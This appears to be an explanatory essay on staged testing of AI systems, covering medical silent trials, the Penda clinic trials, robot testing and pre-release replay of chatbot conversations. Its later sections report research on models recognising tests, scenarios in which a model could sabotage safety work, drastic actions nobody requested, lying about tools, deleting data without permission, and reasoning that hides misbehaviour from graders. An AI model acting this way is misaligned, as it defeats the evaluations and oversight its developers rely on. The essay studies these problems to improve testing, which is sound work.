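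*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing an infant's swollen kidney. Its AUROC, a measure of how well it distinguishes infants with a blockage from those without, fell from 0.90 to 0.50 (chance level). The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. Because three things had changed, the recovery alone doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

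Many silent trials measure less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that qualified. Campanella and colleagues report that these came from 16 countries. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC or the share of positive predictions that were correct. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians on site had established about the patient, and some of those checks were much more thorough than others. Such checks matter because live data can have bad labels too. If the records leave out poor patients' high blood pressure, a silent trial that relies on them will miss the same errors as a test on old records.

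The review also found relatively little discussion of how staff would interact with the tools. Adelaide University, which led the review, adds in its statement *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures with no clinical value and that no formal guidelines exist.

Better guidelines could improve the measurements in silent trials, but these trials can't show how clinicians react to AI advice, because clinicians don't see it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* hid the AI's findings from radiologists. This removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily, but it also meant the study couldn't measure how strong that bias would be. Reactions can matter a great deal, as in the experiment where medical chatbots named the right condition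 far more often than their users did.

### Shadow mode and live use at the Penda clinics

A clinic can measure how clinicians react to a tool by running it live for some of them and silently for others. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, did this with AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

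An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. Penda reviewed 100 of its responses and found none unsafe, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The new version runs automatically and shows a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for optional advice, or a red pop-up for a serious problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

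On January 30, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in shadow mode, recording the warnings they would have received. The first month was an induction period with training. From March 1 to April 18, Penda also coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues.

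| Share of visits | With the tool | Shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Last response red, at the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Last response red, later | 20% | 40% |
| First response red, at the start | 45% | 45–50% |
| First response red, at the end | 35% | 45–50% |

At first, clinicians who saw the warnings left about as many problems unresolved as those who didn't. Later, the clinicians who saw them resolved more problems and also triggered fewer red warnings in the first place, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some problems. Without the shadow-mode group, Penda could not have ruled out a change in the patients or their illnesses as the explanation.

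Penda's quality and IT teams tested AI Consult without finding one fault, which Penda discovered only by watching clinicians at work. The tool had become much slower as the number of simultaneous requests grew, so its advice no longer arrived in time to be useful. After engineers rewrote the code, the average response took less than three seconds. A silent trial with the full number of visits could have recorded the delay, but it would have been less likely to reveal that some clinicians wrote their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine.

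To compare quality of care, 108 doctors judged notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The error rates in the next table follow from the reductions Korom and colleagues report for the main period.

| Type of error | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Relative reduction, main period | Relative reduction, induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
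| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

Because Penda assigned clinicians at random, the difference between the two groups is good evidence that the tool improved the notes. The difference between the two periods is harder to interpret. Korom and colleagues take it as evidence that coaching helped, but Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted when it gave warnings, and clinicians had gained a month's experience. The 95% intervals for the two periods also overlap. For treatment, they are 7% to 18% in the main period and −3% to 11% during induction.

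The doctors judged written notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it. This difference could be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of an almost identical tool, this time designed to measure patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish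 a benefit for patients, though a modest one remains possible. Experts again rated the notes more highly when clinicians had the tool.

It also showed how often clinicians follow good advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%, which a silent trial could not have measured because clinicians would not have seen the advice.

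### From simulation to physical robots

Robot developers usually begin in simulation, where failures cause no damage, and then move to physical trials. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots trustworthy, explains that simulation results are only as reliable as the simulator's model of the world, while physical trials cover few situations and last a limited time.

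More simulated runs don't correct a wrong assumption in the simulator. If it makes cardboard less slippery than it is, a robot can lift a million simulated boxes and still drop real ones. Physical trials would reveal this quickly, but they are a slow way to find rare failures. After 500 lifts without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a warehouse robot that makes 1,000 lifts a day would drop about six boxes a day.

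Precautions can also make early trials less realistic. A developer may first run the robot at half speed in an empty room. At full speed, its arm has four times the kinetic energy and needs about four times the distance to stop with the same braking force, so success at half speed is weak evidence that the robot can stop in time at full speed. If the developer brings in people and raises the speed on the same day, it will be hard to tell which change caused a near miss.

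*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate emergency stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. A robot that hits a shelf but still delivers the box has completed its task, so the developer should record unsafe contacts separately from the success rate at every stage, including in simulation.

In long tasks, an early mistake may become visible only when the robot touches something, so a failure that first appears in physical trials can come from planning software that had the same fault in simulation. The survey recommends treating evidence as applying only to the robot, task and environment tested, and using self-driving cars as a guide but not a template. Household and general-purpose robots have to handle a wider variety of objects and instructions than cars do.

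### When passing one stage justifies the next

Passing one stage can justify moving a system on to a small, closely watched test with a rule for stopping, but it does not justify assuming that the system will probably pass that test too. Passing is evidence against a failure only if a system with that failure would have been less likely to pass. For example, staff do not see a tool's warnings during a silent trial, so a tool whose warnings nurses would ignore is as likely to pass as one whose warnings they would follow, and the hospital learns nothing about that risk from the trial.

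The hospital can instead set conditions that match the risks of the next stage. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires checks for bias across patient groups during the silent stage. Researchers must also document how the tool handles difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before it affects care. These conditions are more useful than a single accuracy threshold because each concerns a failure that the stage can reveal.

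The argument also fails if the system changes between stages. Agweyu and colleagues list a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which came after the first Penda study and even after their own trial saw its first patients in April. The trial also offered clinicians no additional incentives to use the tool. Because of these differences, the trial is only partly a test of the earlier result.

After every update, a developer can repeat the inexpensive stages and compare the old and new versions on the same cases. For a chatbot, one such stage can be replaying past conversations to the new version. If the new version behaves differently, it should return to a small live test. Forbidding updates would keep the evidence limited to a single version, but it would leave patients exposed to known faults.

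Cost limits how realistic the tests can be. *AI as an intervention* calls randomised trials expensive and suggests running silent trials first, measuring an outcome closely related to the one that matters. Reusable software can make silent trials cheaper. Campanella and colleagues built STEP, which finds new cases, runs a model on them and records failures. They used it at three institutions to test a model that predicts a genetic mutation from tissue images. Each institution still had to connect the software to its own systems, and someone has to establish the correct diagnoses.

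If the tool works, delaying its launch also leaves patients exposed to errors it could have prevented. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors a year at Penda's clinics, or about 1,800 for each month of further testing before launch. The later trial makes it less clear how much those errors matter to patients, which is a reason to spend the month measuring patient outcomes instead of reviewing notes.

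### Prospective evidence for medical devices

Few medical AI devices on the US market have publicly registered evidence from the later stages of testing. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025.

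| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient outcomes evaluated | 3 | 0.2% |

Abulibdeh and colleagues call all 34 trials prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the data, but they classify four as retrospective in their breakdown. That leaves 30 devices, or 2.2% of the total, with a prospective trial. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or another substitute for a patient outcome. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

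The search doesn't fully support the title's phrase "actually tested". Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in FDA summaries, some of which they could not open, and they did not systematically look for unregistered studies. Manufacturers may also have unpublished results. The study didn't compare AI devices with other devices, so it can't show that AI devices have less evidence. Still, hospitals can't use unpublished results to judge a device, and most devices would lack a trial even if there were several times as many trials as the study found.

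One cause is the FDA's main route to market, 510(k), which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but generally doesn't require a new prospective trial. If the older device had little evidence behind it, the new one may reach the market with little evidence too. Insurers often pay for authorised devices whether or not anyone has shown that they benefit patients, so a manufacturer gains little from an expensive trial.

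Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing devices in three stages. Before authorisation, manufacturers would test a device on past data from varied groups of patients. Around the time of authorisation, they would run a prospective study in ordinary clinical work with at least 500 participants. After authorisation, a trial with at least 2,000 participants across several sites would measure patient outcomes and compare groups of patients.

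These minimum numbers suit some devices better than others. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, as at Penda, a trial of 1,000 patients with the device and 1,000 without would miss a halving of the failure rate about half the time. It would be far less likely to show whether women and men benefited equally. In intensive care, where bad outcomes are much more common, 2,000 patients could be enough to detect a large effect. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths in primary care could take more than 100,000 patients.

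## Replaying real conversations to a model before release

Before releasing a new version of a chatbot, its developer can add a cheap stage of testing by replaying past conversations to it. A language model may detect from a prompt that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and answer differently. Real conversations help with this problem, which ordinary classifiers do not have. An X-ray classifier, for example, gives the same answer to the same scan in a test and in a clinic.

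### Evaluation awareness

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. They can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and count how often it mentions a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats this count as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Asking the model directly probably gives something closer to an upper bound, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not have thought about it while working.

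The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned, unasked, that it might be in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who only read the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had declined.

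Examining a model's internal activity does not yet reliably show whether it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised a test, while keeping any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They used the sign to check methods for detecting this awareness from the network's internal activity. None was reliable, even though the model mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

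It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues review experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often a model acted covertly, and others in which doing so had little or no effect on its answers.

### Realistic tasks and realistic environments

A model can recognise a test from its task or from its environment. The task is what the model has to do, and the environment is everything around it, such as the user's messages, the files and the results that software tools return. Suppose a coding agent has to correct a date format in a project where every file is three lines long. The task is ordinary, but the short files suggest a test. If the agent instead works in a copy of a real project and has to weaken the monitoring of a new AI model, the environment is convincing, but the task is suspicious because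 few agents ever get such a request.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute collected logs of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarise the task in each log. They then ran the same tasks in a simulated environment, where another language model played the user and the tools. Most of the tested models did worse than chance at telling which of two sessions was simulated. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

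The same environment was much less convincing when the task was unusual. In the institute's main scenarios, the model helps with research at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety work. All the models identified these sessions as more test-like than the real logs. With reasoning switched on, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that the models' awareness of possible testing makes this result harder to interpret.

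They also argue that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspicious. If the same request would arouse the same suspicion in real use, the model should behave the same way there as in the test. This is fair as long as such requests stay rare. A model that behaves well because it takes every such request for a test might stop once the requests become routine.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make invented scenarios more realistic, starting from Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. In their method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. They then showed the tested model a finished audit beside a real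 transcript and asked which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

| Model | Ordinary audit chosen | Refined audit chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The real transcripts were 20 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, so differences in subject may explain part of the remaining gap. For coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested model inside the software that coding agents normally use. That raised the share from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5.

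The refined audits were more realistic, but they also strayed further from what they were meant to test. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person to turn to. The refined audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell, while the scores of the other three models rose. A lower score on a more realistic test can therefore mean that the test no longer includes the situation that led to the behaviour.

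### Deployment simulation, step by step

Developers can avoid inventing situations by starting from real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Give each of these openings to the new model and let it write the next reply. As in a silent trial, no user sees the result.
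3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model, and count the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 new replies for harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The last step makes it possible to check the forecast, which can't be done with a score on invented prompts.

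The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data. The grader checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

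Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved its software and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. For the earlier releases, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

The replayed conversations did not look like tests to GPT-5.2. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked the model to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for conventional tests, including coding and mathematics benchmarks. GPT-5.2's reasoning also mentioned graders or oversight in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of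 cases in the conventional tests.

### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI already had a collection of difficult prompts, real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these prompts on the nine categories that both cover. In 13 cases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

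Part of this lead comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the difficult prompts in that category, so the prompts predicted no change, which counts as a miss. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16. The simulation still did better, but by less than in the headline figures.

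Replaying conversations also forecasts the rate itself. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as one from 10 to 100. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

GPT-5.1 introduced a habit called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The automated search for new misbehaviour would have found this habit before release. For GPT-5.4, it found nothing new in real conversations. Finding one fairly common habit is little evidence of how well the method would find others, and OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

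### What they got wrong

A developer can also forecast misbehavior without simulation, by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat this assumption, but for GPT-5.4 it did not. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases they later counted. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

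An early version of this result looked more favourable, partly because someone had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse guide to GPT-5.4. The researchers found and reported the mistake. They also corrected an error in the forecasts from difficult prompts. The simulation still beat those forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcome.

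Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how large the successes and failures were.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
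| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast that lying about tools would triple, which was almost exactly right and could not have been predicted from the old rate. It also forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and a developer who trusted that forecast would have considered the problem solved. Instead, calculator hacking tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate.

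Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is of limited help because nobody knows before release which categories will change. The comparison also favors the simulation in those 11 categories, because the old rates are by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them.

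### Why a high correlation proves so little

Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and nearly any forecast will rank those two correctly. A correlation across categories mostly measures whether a forecast gets these easy rankings right.

On a logarithmic scale, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of 0.88 with the published rates. Using the old GPT-5.2 rates unchanged as the forecast gives a correlation of 0.87 without running the new model, so the simulation adds little by this measure.

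A launch decision depends more on what will change. Across categories, the correlation between predicted and real changes is only about 0.39. It rises to 0.73 without calculator hacking, so that one category accounts for much of the weakness. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the predicted and real changes start from the same measured rate for GPT-5.2, and any chance error in that rate shifts both in the same direction.

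### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separate the two by running a third simulation after release, in which they replay GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations are then the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any difference from the real rate comes from the environment. Comparing this simulation with the original forecast shows the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations. As ratios, the two errors multiply:

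forecast / real rate = (replay of new conversations / real rate) × (forecast / replay of new conversations)

Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, replaying the new conversations gives 10, and the forecast from old conversations was 20. The environment lowers the rate by a factor of four, and using old conversations doubles it. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is half the real rate. If engineers perfected the environment and nothing else changed, the forecast would be 80, twice the real rate.

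For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which OpenAI has since replaced.

Before releasing a model, a developer can run the same check on the previous one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, reports this check for GPT-5.5. The simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. OpenAI then compares the simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, not with the old model's real rates. If the environment halves every rate for both models, the halving cancels out, but if it suppresses a habit that only the new model has, the comparison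 will understate that habit.

By this comparison, OpenAI forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by about 40%. The company used a lenient statistical test that gives a false alarm one time in ten, and it didn't correct for the number of tests, so in 20 such tests about two changes would look real by chance.

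OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A developer that improves its method with every release never finds out how accurate the method is unless it also keeps the old version running until it has the real rates.

### Four premises

The step from replayed conversations to a forecast depends on four premises:

1. Future users will resemble past ones.
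2. One reply is enough to judge the model.
3. Tools respond as they would in real use.
4. The grader is right.

The mix of conversations changes even when the model stays the same. In the ChatGPT data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users did not cause all of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent weeks, but that would not help if a new feature brought requests that no old conversation contains. The sample also leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and software built on OpenAI's models, so the forecasts give little information about those uses.

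Replaying a single reply leaves the old model's earlier replies in place. If the new model would have flattered the user from the start, the conversation might have been different by the fifth message. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The check with GPT-5.4's own conversations also supports replaying only one reply. Those conversations contain GPT-5.4's earlier replies, and using them instead of the old model's conversations changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. But the grader judged only the last reply in each conversation, so it could miss a harm that builds up over many replies. The forecast rate of encouraging emotional dependence was about a third of the actual rate (10.6 against 32.1 per 100,000), though the published figures do not show why.

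Sessions that involve tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, each of which depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff used Codex, its coding agent. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. With a plain simulator, the judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could see the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that date, look up past responses and read from network services. The original session helps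 less when the new model acts differently from the original one.

The grader is the same before and after release, so the forecast can match the later measurement even if both are wrong. Suppose a grader catches 90% of a certain misbehaviour and also wrongly flags 20 in every 100,000 replies. If the true rate doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the measured rate rises from 29 to 38, an increase of less than a third. A perfect simulation would predict the same increase.

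### Premises under strain in a newer model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. A grader flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have causes other than better behaviour.

Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so part of the gap may reflect how Astra tends to reason rather than the quality of the simulation. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This doesn't exclude tasks where Astra recognized a test without mentioning it. GPT-5.6 Sol,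 used as a judge, mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time, which OpenAI considers more informative. But Astra may detect differences that Sol does not.

The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. Some flags could therefore be missing because the grader could no longer detect the misbehaviour. This is more of a worry for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing a task badly, than for very destructive actions, which are usually visible without the reasoning.

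Even so, the replay produced fewer signs of awareness of being tested than invented scenarios did. When the testing company Apollo Research tested Astra on its own scenarios, the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of cases at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

### Public conversations as test data

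Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat. It contains a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting the collectors publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations to five OpenAI models and compared the results with rates from private data.

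The public chats gave less accurate forecasts. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts made with WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Across their five models, Sheahan and Carroll found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For a behaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000, that range runs from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

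Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader needs the reasoning to know that the model was unsure.

WildChat is weakest on work with tools. By one measure, errors in the six categories most connected with such work, including lying about tools and calculator hacking, were about 37 times as large as in the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Real conversations also contain some test cues. The users were anonymous, and Donnelly and colleagues note that this may have attracted more toxic requests and attempts to break a model's rules, which can look like tests. The unmodified Qwen3.5-27B identified 9.5% of WildChat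 conversations as possible evaluations.

Companies do not share their users' conversations with one another, but public data make it possible to compare their models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat openings to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising, because Petri looks for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios and WildChat contains mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also shows in serious situations, or that common faults, such as invented facts, may drive both scores. In the second case, the agreement would not be evidence that either test measures rare and dangerous cases.

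An OpenAI judge may also favour answers from other OpenAI models, which Sheahan and Carroll compare to marking one's own homework. They got nearly the same ranking with a different judge, o3, but it is also an OpenAI model. The conversations are public, so an outsider can repeat the test with a judge from another company.

Outsiders still can't confirm how often a model misbehaves in real use. They depend on OpenAI's comparison of public conversations with its private data, which covers only OpenAI's models. WildChat may predict those models best because its conversations came from ChatGPT's predecessors. Sheahan and Carroll ask other companies to make the same comparison. Each company could publish the size of the forecast errors without releasing any conversations, and outsiders would then know how far to trust a WildChat forecast for that company's next model.
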